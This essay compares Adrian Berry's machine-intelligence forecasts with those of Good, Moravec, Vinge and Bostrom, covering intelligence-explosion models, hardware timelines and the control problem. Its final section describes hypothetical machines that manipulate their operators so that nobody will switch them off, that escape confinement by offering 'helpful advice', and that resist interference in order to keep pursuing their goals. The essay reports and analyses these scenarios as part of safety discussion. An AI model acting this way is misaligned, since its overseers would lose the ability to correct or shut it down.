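# Adrian Berry's forecasts of superintelligent machines, compared with those of Good, Moravec, Vinge and Bostrom

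## What Adrian Berry forecast about intelligent machines

Adrian Berry (1937–2016) was a British science journalist who wrote popular books about the distant future. He was science correspondent of The Daily Telegraph, which his family owned for sixty years, from 1977 to 1996, and then its consulting editor for science. His bestseller *The Next Ten Thousand Years* (1974) describes the spread of civilisation into space, and in 1983 he published a book on computers, *The Super-Intelligent Machine*. SF Encyclopedia's *Berry, Adrian* also lists two science-fiction novels, and describes *The Iron Sun* (1977), his book on travel through black holes, as lively but not altogether rigorous. He wrote for readers with no scientific training. In *Hand it to Adrian Berry RIP*, a younger science writer recalls that Berry once interrupted him to ask what "chirality" meant, and on hearing that it meant handedness,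 told him to use that word instead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Four writers are much better known than Berry for forecasting one. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, published a paper in 1965 on what he called the ultraintelligent machine, which would far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Gizmodo notes that one paragraph of the paper appears regularly in later books on the subject. Hans Moravec, whom Booklist (1998) introduced as a pioneer designer of robots, set out his expectations in the essay *The Age of Robots* (1993) and the book *Robot* (1998). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, wrote "The Coming Technological Singularity" in 1993. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and a reader who revisited it in *Book Review* (2026)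 judged many of its predictions "spot on".

Berry's forecasts are harder to establish than those of the other four because so little of his writing on machines is in circulation. The best evidence is *Cobbling up thought* (Berry, 1988), a letter of about two hundred words to the British weekly The Spectator, in which he defended the idea that machines could be taught to think. The evidence for his books consists of one passage that a reader copied out, a handful of reviews, and library records. The full texts may well contain forecasts that these sources don't mention.

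### *The Next Ten Thousand Years*

In his 1974 book, Berry argued that growth has no fixed limit. This outline of the book comes from readers' reviews on the Goodreads page *The next ten thousand years*. According to a reader named Alex, Berry began by disputing predictions that energy and raw materials would run short, and expected fusion power and plastics to replace oil and metals when they ran out. Industry would then move into space, starting with colonies on the Moon. Other readers describe later stages, in which people would make Venus habitable by scattering algae into its atmosphere and take Jupiter apart to build a ring or sphere around the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson had proposed such a structure as a way for a civilisation to capture most of its star's light. People would then travel out into the galaxy, using "holes" in space to get round the speed-of-light limit.

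Berry denied that scarcity would stop growth, yet by Alex's account he kept invoking it as the reason for building on the Moon. The two positions are consistent if shortage drives people into space and space then relieves the shortage. But that argument requires each step to be feasible, which is the point the readers find least persuasive. Alex hints at the problem of relying on plastics once the oil is gone, and a reviewer writing in 2013 objects that algae need water, which Venus lacks. Alex adds that Berry never made much of a positive case for limitless growth, and that in the closing chapter he even suggested that the universe might be optimised for this one path of development.

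Readers also differ on what Berry thought would happen to people. One, who signs as Darjeeling, took the book to say that humanity's manifest destiny is to rule the galaxy. Another, Terence, remembered the book as dispassionate and its author as having no difficulty contemplating the end of human life.

The most important passage for comparing Berry with later writers on AI is about Francis Bacon (1561–1626), the English philosopher and statesman who urged his contemporaries to gain power over nature through organised experiment. Darjeeling transcribed it from the last chapter, so the words are Berry's own. Berry credited Bacon with giving a new impetus to a long trend towards "ever greater mechanisation". He wrote that Hitler and Mao had rebelled against Bacon's philosophy. Hitler drove genuine scientists out of Germany and failed, while Mao changed his policy when he saw that it was ruining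 China. Berry predicted that every future rebellion would also fail, whatever its ideology and whether it used propaganda, terror or war. He wrote that the "Baconian scheme can be delayed, but it cannot be stopped", and warned that those who challenged it risked the answer that Japan's leaders received at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Berry's examples suggest a mechanism that he did not spell out in this passage. A country that turns against science becomes weaker than the countries that keep it, and must then return to science or lose to them. If so, nobody can halt a technology permanently. A government that gives one up leaves it to its rivals, and even a worldwide movement would only delay the technology. Berry did not apply this reasoning to thinking machines in the passage, but it implies that a ban on them would only delay them. Vinge drew that conclusion explicitly in 1993, arguing that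 the competitive advantage of automation is too great for everyone to forgo.

Berry's argument is weaker than its tone suggests. Two dictators are a small sample, and Hitler is an awkward example because his regime expelled physicists while building the first long-range ballistic missile. Both regimes also turned on science in general. A society that forbids one line of work but keeps its laboratories open gives up much less, and its rivals gain much less from its restraint. Berry also sets no deadline. If a fifty-year halt still counts as a delay, no evidence could ever show him to be wrong.

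Besides being delayed or stopped, research can also resume under new rules. In 1974, the year the book came out, a group of molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments in splicing DNA. The work resumed after a conference the following year, under new safety rules. Berry could fairly have called this a delay, but the pause also changed how scientists did the work, which may be all that someone worried about a dangerous technology wants from a pause.

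In a passage that does not name Berry, a writer in The Spectator (1975) complained that growth optimists often had little more to go on than the observation that in any of the past few centuries it would have been correct to predict that society would survive another year. The complaint also applies to Berry, who inferred in his law of progress that a trend must continue because it has continued so far.

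### *The Super-Intelligent Machine* and the later books

The Bacon passage gives Berry's view of how technology advances but contains no prediction about artificial minds. The closest it comes to machine intelligence is the word "mechanisation". A machine can mechanise work without thinking, as a power loom does.

The obvious place to look for a forecast by Berry is *The Super-Intelligent Machine: An Electronic Odyssey*, which Jonathan Cape published in London in 1983. Open Library's entry lists 182 pages, with an index and a five-page bibliography, and librarians classed the book under computer science. The entry links to a scanned copy but has no description or reader reviews. It establishes the book's subject, but finding out whether Berry expected machines to overtake people, by what date, and with what precautions would require reading the book.

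The title of Berry's book isn't enough to establish what he forecast, because in the popular writing of those years an "intelligent" machine could be almost anything. In a book published the same year, another Englishman, G. L. Simons, predicted that computers would surpass their designers and that machines would reproduce, according to Kirkus Reviews (1983). He also thought that laws might one day have to protect people from computers, or computers from people.

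*The Fifth Generation*, by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, on Japan's plans for a new kind of computer, was at the modest end. In *The fifth generation*, a 1984 review for the home-computer magazine Sinclair User, Gilbert complained that the book's idea of AI came down to a machine that stores a great deal of data and returns it in whatever form the user wants. In the same issue, Alexander Macphee, a systems analyst, attacked a speech by the inventor Sir Clive Sinclair, who had forecast superintelligent silicon life forms that would serve humans as "menial slaves". Macphee thought the forecast foolish, and asked how beings of superior intelligence could be treated as slaves and what rights they would have. Berry's title would suit a book at either end of this range.

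*The Next 500 Years* followed in 1995. Author Wars lists Headline as its first publisher and a 2015 ebook from Book Guild. The best available account of its contents is *Berry, Adrian*, a short 1996 notice by Doug, a teacher choosing books for a freshman seminar. Doug found some interesting predictions, which Berry tried to justify by comparing them with recent history, but thought "sour" politics intruded too often. He did not say what the predictions were, so Berry's views on computers are as uncertain for the 1990s as for 1983.

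A little more is on record about *The Giant Leap* (1999), a book on travel to the stars. In the Kirkus Reviews summary (2001), the travellers are human and most are in suspended animation. The reviewer picked out only one use of computers, elaborate games to keep the waking crew from loneliness. One reviewer's selection proves little about a 352-page book, but the interstellar travel described in the review centres on people. The reviewer found Berry as optimistic as he had been in 1974, saying that he took the exploration of other solar systems as a given and cared more about the big picture than the cost.

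### The letter of 1988

The main available source for Berry's views on machine intelligence itself is his letter in The Spectator of 4 June 1988. A correspondent, Matthew Huntbach, had dismissed the prospects for teaching machines to think as a "load of cobblers" and said that machines had hardly progressed at all in discovering how to do things. Berry replied that they had "progressed mightily" and gave three examples from games. In 1961 A. L. Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that consistently beat him, a computer had since defeated the world backgammon champion, and chess machines could by then routinely beat everyone except grandmasters.

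Berry went on to claim that good chess requires genuine "thinking". By his account, the programmers tell the machine little more than the rules and the object of the game, and its winning method is "entirely its own creation". He also claimed, quoting Hans Berliner, who had written the backgammon program, that a machine that had mastered chess "could soon be adapted into one which could manage much of human affairs".

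Berry's description of chess programs was wrong for 1988. Besides the rules, their programmers wrote a procedure for searching through possible moves and a formula for scoring positions by such things as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. Samuel's program came closer to what Berry had in mind, since it adjusted its own scoring through play, but Samuel had chosen most of the features it scored. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which did start from the rules and work out the rest by playing against itself, so Berry's sentence holds up well as an account of what machines would one day do.

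Berry's step from chess to human affairs was a poorer guess. Macphee had given the reason in 1984, when he pointed out that a chess program operates in a closed world of fixed rules, unlike people dealing with most human problems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but nobody could adapt it to run anything else. The AI systems that now handle a wide range of intellectual work were developed by training on enormous quantities of text, and owe little to chess programs. Still, Huntbach's dismissal, "load of cobblers", now looks more mistaken than anything in Berry's reply.

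In 1988 Berry also quoted three scientists who, he said, had written "recently" in the IBM Journal of Research and Development that a machine able to win at chess would have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The line is almost certainly from a paper that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon published in that journal thirty years earlier, in 1958. Bostrom quotes the same sentence in *Superintelligence* as an example of what people mistakenly believed about chess before a special-purpose program turned out to be enough.

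The letter gives little detail as a forecast. Berry gave no date for the defeat of the grandmasters, and "soon", which is Berliner's word, means soon after that defeat. Machines would then manage much of people's affairs. Berry presumably welcomed this, since he offered it as a rebuke to pessimism, but he did not say who would supervise the machines. He also did not claim that machines would exceed human ability in almost every field, or that they would go on to design better machines, the step Good's argument depends on.

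Berry mentioned no danger and no safeguard, although The Spectator (1988) had raised the subject three weeks earlier in a long report on AI research, which may have started the correspondence. The reporter asked a Dr Mowforth, of the Turing Institute in Glasgow, about living alongside purposeful intelligences that never need rest. Mowforth's solution was to pull out the plug. This did not reassure the reporter, who had heard of research into biological computers that would draw their power from sunlight, and who ended the article with the thought that beings made in the image of their makers have a history of betraying them. Berry's letter was only two hundred words long and answered a man who thought that machines would never think, so the omission is poor evidence that Berry had no opinion about the danger.

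## How and when machines would pass human intelligence

In Berry's letter, people would adapt a chess machine to manage human affairs. Good had described a different process in 1965, in which machines take over the work of improving machines. Later writers built on his argument, but it doesn't supply a date. Moravec and Vinge based their dates mainly on the falling price of computing.

### Machines that design machines

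Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only two sentences for the argument. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

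Good had been close to the idea for years. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably match human intelligence once it "could do its own programming". The 1965 paper also answers B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody needed to build a machine with a man's intelligence because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he did not explain how he arrived at that figure.

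Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 follows from them, and if the first ultraintelligent machine was about the best that people could build, the machines it designs should be better. Step 4 does not follow, because the improvements could keep shrinking. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, its successor 1.5 and the next 1.75, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine is a better designer than its predecessor, but none reaches 2.

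For an explosion to happen, designing ability has to keep up with the difficulty of the next improvement. Each improvement can be harder than the last, as long as designing ability rises enough to match. This can be seen in an equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge, which Toby Ord applies to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If A is the capability of an AI system, A grows at the rate kAʳ, where k is a constant. When r is 1, A doubles at regular intervals. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and in the equation A becomes infinite at a definite date, although Ord expects something to stop the real process first.

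One version of the model tracks the efficiency of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers. In that version r = 1 + λ − β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that they duplicate some of each other's work. With invented values of 0.7 for λ and 0.5 for β, r is 1.2 and there is an explosion even though each idea takes more effort than the last. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and there is no explosion. Good estimated neither quantity, so his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen was too strong.

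Ord adds that the standard equation leaves out the time needed to build and test each successor. If this always takes at least three months, capability may still climb enormously, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software alone could plausibly keep progress accelerating, without waiting for new chips, but software experiments also take time.

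Bostrom gave a more general rule in *Superintelligence*, that the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a machine supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence I, and starts at I = 1. Let recalcitrance start at k = 1.44, which would make intelligence double every year if it stayed constant.

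| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Intelligence after t years | First doubling | Thousandfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant (k) | I/k | e^(t/k) | 12 months | 10 years |
| Falling (k/I) | I²/k | 1/(1 − t/k) | under 9 months | about 17 months |
| Rising (kI) | 1/k | 1 + t/k | about 17 months | about 1,440 years |

All three machines start out improving at the same speed, so it is hard to tell from early progress which course a machine is on. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) is the source of the case with rising recalcitrance, and showed that it turns exponential growth into linear growth. Benthall's complaint that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance is not quite fair. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom expected steeply diminishing returns from improving human brains through diet and public health. He thought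 AI might be easier to improve, because a project could buy more hardware, a machine could read the whole internet, or a single missing insight could make everything else work.

Bostrom called the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence a fast takeoff if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The feedback from self-improvement would become strong at what he called the crossover, when the system does most of the work of improving itself.

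Grace doubted that a project would get there easily. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, she argued, its staff would save perhaps 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement would arrive barely sooner. She also asked why a machine wouldn't already have read the internet by the time it reached human level. Developers trained language models on much of the web long before the models could do a researcher's job, which largely ruled out reading the internet as a source of sudden improvement at human level.

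Parts of Good's loop already exist. Ord lists examples, which he calls minor, of AI finding better algorithms for training neural networks and multiplying matrices, helping to write the code of new AI systems, and running experiments to improve them. Forethought cites evidence that leading systems can outperform human experts on some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit.

Models have done less well at judging which research is worth doing. The AI company Anthropic built a benchmark from pairs of AI-safety research proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model and the best of those tested, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark is a rough measure, because the experts' first judgments agreed with those of other researchers only 53%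 of the time. Anthropic raised that figure by having the experts discuss their scores and keeping only the judgments they felt sure of.

None of this evidence measures how fast improvements are getting harder to find compared with how fast the machines are getting better at finding them, and that comparison determines whether progress levels off or leads to an intelligence explosion.

### Reading a year off the price of computing

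To forecast a year, Moravec estimated how much computing would match a brain, then extended the trend in the price of computing to find when an affordable machine would have that much. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he used the retina to estimate how much computing would match a given amount of nerve tissue. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points of an image, ten times a second, and a robot-vision program needed about a hundred instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take about 10⁹ instructions a second.

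For *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by neuron count and got 10¹³ operations a second. A $10,000 workstation in the mid-1980s ran at about 10⁶. Computers at that price had to become ten million times faster, which takes a little over 23 doublings. Counting from 1985, a doubling every eighteen months gives 2020, and a doubling every two years gives 2031. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his forecasts, he recalled the answer as 2020 or 2030. He gave 2010 as the date for a ten-million-dollar supercomputer with the power of a brain, though a wiki page, *Hans Moravec*, gives it as his 1988 date for human-level AI.

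His first forecasts had given much earlier dates. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performed 10¹² operations a second, and thought that a million of Intel's new microprocessors, connected together on a budget like that of the Apollo Moon programme, could match it in about ten years. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for this, and he hoped instead that a supercomputer of the kind weapons laboratories bought would match the brain in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too and was waiting for cheap machines. His dates moved back mostly because he came to expect people to spend less.

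In *Robot* (1998), Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume instead, since neurons in the brain tend to be larger, and the computing requirement rose to 10¹⁴ operations per second. He also lowered the price of the machine to $1,000. If computing power per dollar doubled every eighteen months, these changes should have delayed his forecast by ten years. But the price of computing had been falling faster than before, so the date stayed at about 2030.

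The method tolerates large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted the signals crossing synapses, the junctions between neurons, and got an upper estimate of about 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's. If computer speeds double every twelve to eighteen months, a thousandfold error shifts the forecast by only ten to fifteen years. An error about the trend in speeds is more serious, and Bostrom trusted that trend for only about fifteen years ahead.

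The usual objection is that a fast computer still needs a program. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory. He joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec replied that AI researchers had never had enough computing power to test this view. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines available to AI programs stayed at about a million instructions a second, which he compared to an insect. When their power began to double every year after 1990, programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across country. More power also let programs learn from examples what programmers had previously written by hand.

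Later events mostly support Moravec. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. Developers now use it to train models with many billions of adjustable connections. They also needed new network designs, but much of the software that McCarthy was waiting for came from running an old method on far bigger computers.

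Moravec's calculation leaves out the computation needed for training. Developers use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a large model, which would take a computer running at his brain-equivalent 10¹⁴ operations a second about three thousand years. He had foreseen part of this, since he expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times more powerful and then copy the results into each machine.

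### Other routes and the experts' dates

Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that superhuman intelligence might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks together with their users, from computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, or from biological improvement of the brain. He thought improving human minds was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, and suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

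Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. This reason is weaker than it looks, because all but the biological route depend largely on better hardware and could stall together. Extending the hardware trend, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected many false starts with the software, so machines would probably become self-aware only after hardware was much more powerful than the brain. He expected superhuman machines to follow soon after human-level ones.

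Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast was wrong, which Berry did not do for his law of progress. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, computer hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Engineers would then be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s.

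In 2014 Bostrom listed paths similar to Vinge's: artificial intelligence, biological improvement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. He added whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in fine detail and running the result as software. In 1998 he had defined a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and had excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he allowed for a collective superintelligence, made up of many lesser minds working together.

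For dates, Bostrom relied on a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller. *Superintelligence* reports that 170 people, most of them AI researchers, estimated when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Seventy-two respondents had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and were presumably more inclined than most to expect it. Bostrom thought the answers gave too little probability to late dates.

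### The forecasts and the record

These dates are for different events. Moravec's date is for affordable hardware with the power of a brain, the survey's is for machines with human-level ability, and Good's and Vinge's are for machines that surpass human intelligence.

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but none appeared. A single miss at those odds would prove little, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources, found several others by Good. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted the intelligence explosion for 1978. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. He was more optimistic than most of the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British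 and American computer scientists, 42% thought adult human-level intelligence was more than fifty years away.

Good was much more accurate about what the machine would be like. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would work in parallel, learn by reinforcement and have high linguistic ability. Apart from his suggestion that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons, this is a fair description of a modern language model.

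Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Grace (2015) found prices close to the curve he had drawn in 1997, which reached the human level around 2020. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2025 for about $2,000 does roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. The humanlike robots have not followed. Moravec had pictured computing as a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, covering arithmetic first, then chess and theorem-proving, and last the peaks of movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Machines could converse much sooner than that picture implies, while household robots are still clumsy.

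Vinge's window has four years left. The sign of failure he named did not appear, because computing power kept growing through the 2000s, although increasingly by adding processors rather than speeding up each one. Bostrom's 1998 forecast of superintelligence within the first third of this century runs to 2033. AI systems now outdo specialists in much of mathematics and programming, but none yet greatly exceeds people in almost every field, so both forecasts remain open.

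Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that published dates for the arrival of AI did not converge, and that experts' dates looked no different from other people's. On this evidence, a science journalist such as Berry had about as good a chance as an expert of naming the right year. They put more trust in explicit models than in judgment, which would favour Moravec's calculations over Good's estimate.

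### Berry's steady progress

Berry named no year in either the Bacon passage of 1974 or the letter of 1988, and neither contains Good's loop. He came closest when he claimed that chess programs devise their own winning methods, but such a program improves its play without building a better program. In Bostrom's terms, all the optimization power in these two texts comes from people. Rival nations keep mechanisation going in the 1974 passage, and somebody adapts the chess machine to other work in the 1988 letter. *The Super-Intelligent Machine* may have gone further.

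Steady progress of this kind could still take machines past human intelligence. Moravec's calculation requires only that engineers keep making computers cheaper every year, and Vinge, like Berry, relied on competition to make them do so. But Berry had no measure of how far machines had to go. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Moravec used the match to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. The machine did the equivalent of about three trillion instructions a second, and only at chess. That was a thirtieth of his figure for a human being, so he still didn't expect machines to match people until the 2020s. Berry had treated mastery of chess as nearly the last step, and what he expected "soon" has still not happened after 29 years.

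## Whether such machines could be controlled

A forecast that machines will become powerful doesn't settle whether people could restrain them or whether the machines would share people's aims. A machine has an aim, in this sense, if it reliably acts to bring about an outcome, whether or not it has feelings. Good aims reduce the need for restraint, and being able to switch a machine off makes bad aims less dangerous. Researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Bostrom's broader term, the "control problem", also covers limiting what a superintelligence can do.

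All five writers expected powerful machines, but their views otherwise differ. In his letter, Berry predicted only that machines would manage much of human affairs.

| Writer | Could people restrain the machines? | Would the machines want what people want? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Switching them off might fail | Only if people gave them that aim |
| Moravec | Doubtful, since machines would have the advantage in any competition | He did not make this a condition for building them |
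| Vinge | No | Not reliably, though people could influence how things began |
| Bostrom | Only for a time | Not without great care in design |
| Berry | Not discussed in the available texts | Not discussed in the available texts |

### Good's warnings

Good gave the earliest of these warnings in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), which was based on a lecture at an IBM laboratory. He predicted that once machines designed better machines, people would no longer need to work. The result would be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing was therefore to give them "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how to do that.

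Good thought that no mechanical brain would be much use until it neared a critical size, so people would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He suggested that research on programs for ordinary computers would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. In Bostrom's terms, Good was arguing for a slower takeoff.

Good's 1965 paper predicted that people would not need to invent anything after the ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is close to circular, because people would have to trust the machine's advice on how to control it before they had any control. A weaker machine, whose advice people could still check, might avoid this problem by helping them prepare for a stronger one, but only if they could tell whether it was really docile or only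 appeared to be.

Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world someone had put at £100,000 million or more. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant. Yet he opened the same paper by stating that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

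By 1970 Good was worried enough to propose, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, an association for dealing with the dangers. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, quotes his answer to people who thought they could always cut the power. He argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

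Early in this story, the machine gives people advice they find convenient, without overpowering anyone. By the end, nobody near the switch is willing to use it. The story assumes that the machine has a reason to stay on. Good did not give one in that passage, but Bostrom later did.

In 1982 Good asked whether philosophers had to solve the problems of ethics before engineers could design an ethical machine. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them. This approach has the same weakness as the docility condition, since a machine with bad aims might give a bad answer.

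Good's last known comment dates from 1998. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat reports finding it in a biographical note that Good submitted when he received a computing award. Nobody read the note out at the ceremony. Writing of himself in the third person, Good said he suspected that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

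Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is right about Good's hopes but overstates the change in his reasoning. Good had already written of extermination in 1959, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive. He later changed his mind about which outcome to expect. His reason also appears in Berry's passage on Bacon, where rivalry between nations defeats every attempt to turn back from technology. Good came to despair over the same rivalry that Berry had taken as a promise of progress.

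### Confinement, and a case for going ahead

Vinge complained in 1993 that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is a reasonable criticism of the 1965 passage he was quoting, but Good had explored those consequences in some depth in his story about the power switch.

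Vinge argued mainly against Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, who thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. *The Coming Technological Singularity* answers with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with a limited data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you. You can do two years of thinking in the time they do about a minute's worth. Over a period of years, as you experience them, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

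Speed alone would not free the prisoner, however. If the masters accepted only one short message a week, the prisoner would have some 19,000 years to compose each one but few chances to learn how they react. Vinge's argument is stronger when the masters need the advice, which is presumably why they built the machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces a 1966 passage in which a writer named Cade describes this dilemma. A government that restricts the data its machine receives makes the machine less useful for decisions, but a government that lifts the restriction has in effect surrendered control of the nation.

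Vinge also regarded a sped-up human mind as only "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years, and he expected the later machines to differ from people in quality as well as speed. People trying to confine a machine whose reasoning they couldn't follow would have little hope of knowing which of its advice was safe.

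Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. This isn't always true, since training language models to follow instructions made them more useful to customers as well as easier to direct. His point holds better for a rule that forbids something profitable, because a company or an army gains by dropping such a rule.

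Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, but thought there might be more frightening ones, since machines might treat people the way people treat animals. He thought people might be able to make the outcome less harmful by the way they started the process, although he admitted that the right way might not be clear.

Moravec accepted the threat but argued for building the machines anyway. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", and that even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. But he argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the Sun would sooner or later destroy a culture that stood still. A larger and more competentculture can cope with larger disasters, which are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving for ever.

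The mathematics is sound. Suppose the risk of destruction is 10% in the first century and halves in each century after that. The chance of surviving every century is then about 81%. If the risk stays at 10%, the chance of survival drops below 1% after 44 centuries and keeps falling towards zero.

The argument supports eventual growth much better than it supports haste. The Sun will not expand for billions of years, and large asteroids rarely strike. If natural dangers carry a risk of, say, one in ten thousand per century, waiting a century to make the machines safer is worthwhile if it lowers their risk by more than one in ten thousand. Moravec could reply that competition leaves nobody free to wait, but that reply relies on competition rather than on natural dangers.

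His argument also concerns the survival of "our culture", which machines might carry on without people. *The Age of Robots* moves from robots that act as "literal-minded slaves" to machines that reason like humans and could be humanity's successors. If the machines are heirs, being replaced by them looks less like a defeat. Good had seen a difficulty with this in 1970. He wrote that a society of machines without consciousness might carry on in complex and interesting ways, but that it would be pointless because nobody would be there to be interested.

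### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom began with his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which concerns how well an agent reaches its goals, not which goals it has. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard.

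Some people expect a more intelligent machine to arrive at wiser and kinder goals by itself. According to Burden's *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), Bostrom meant the thesis as an answer to them. They can reply that a superintelligence would understand ethics better than people do, but a mind can understand a moral principle without acting on it. A fraudster, for example, has to understand trust very well. Their reply succeeds only if moral knowledge motivates every mind that has it, and engineers would be rash to rely on that.

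A more practical objection is that the thesis concerns possible minds, while developers build particular ones. Language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so their goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. This objection is correct. The thesis shows that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, but it can't show that bad ones are likely. That depends on how training shapes a model's aims.

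The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Its goal therefore gives it a reason, which Good's machine lacked, to care about its power switch.

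A modest goal does not remove the problem either. Burden describes a version in which the machine should make one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has an incentive to keep counting and to convert the planet into counting equipment.

These examples assume a machine that maximises its expected score without limit. Burden points out that human beings are intelligent but do not obviously behave like that, so a superintelligence might not either. But people, though poor maximisers, still avoid death and collect money, because both help with nearly anything else they want. A machine that plans well and pursues a lasting goal would have the same reason to protect itself and gather resources. The objection still weakens the conclusion, since a machine with mild preferences might value its survival without taking over a planet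 to protect it.

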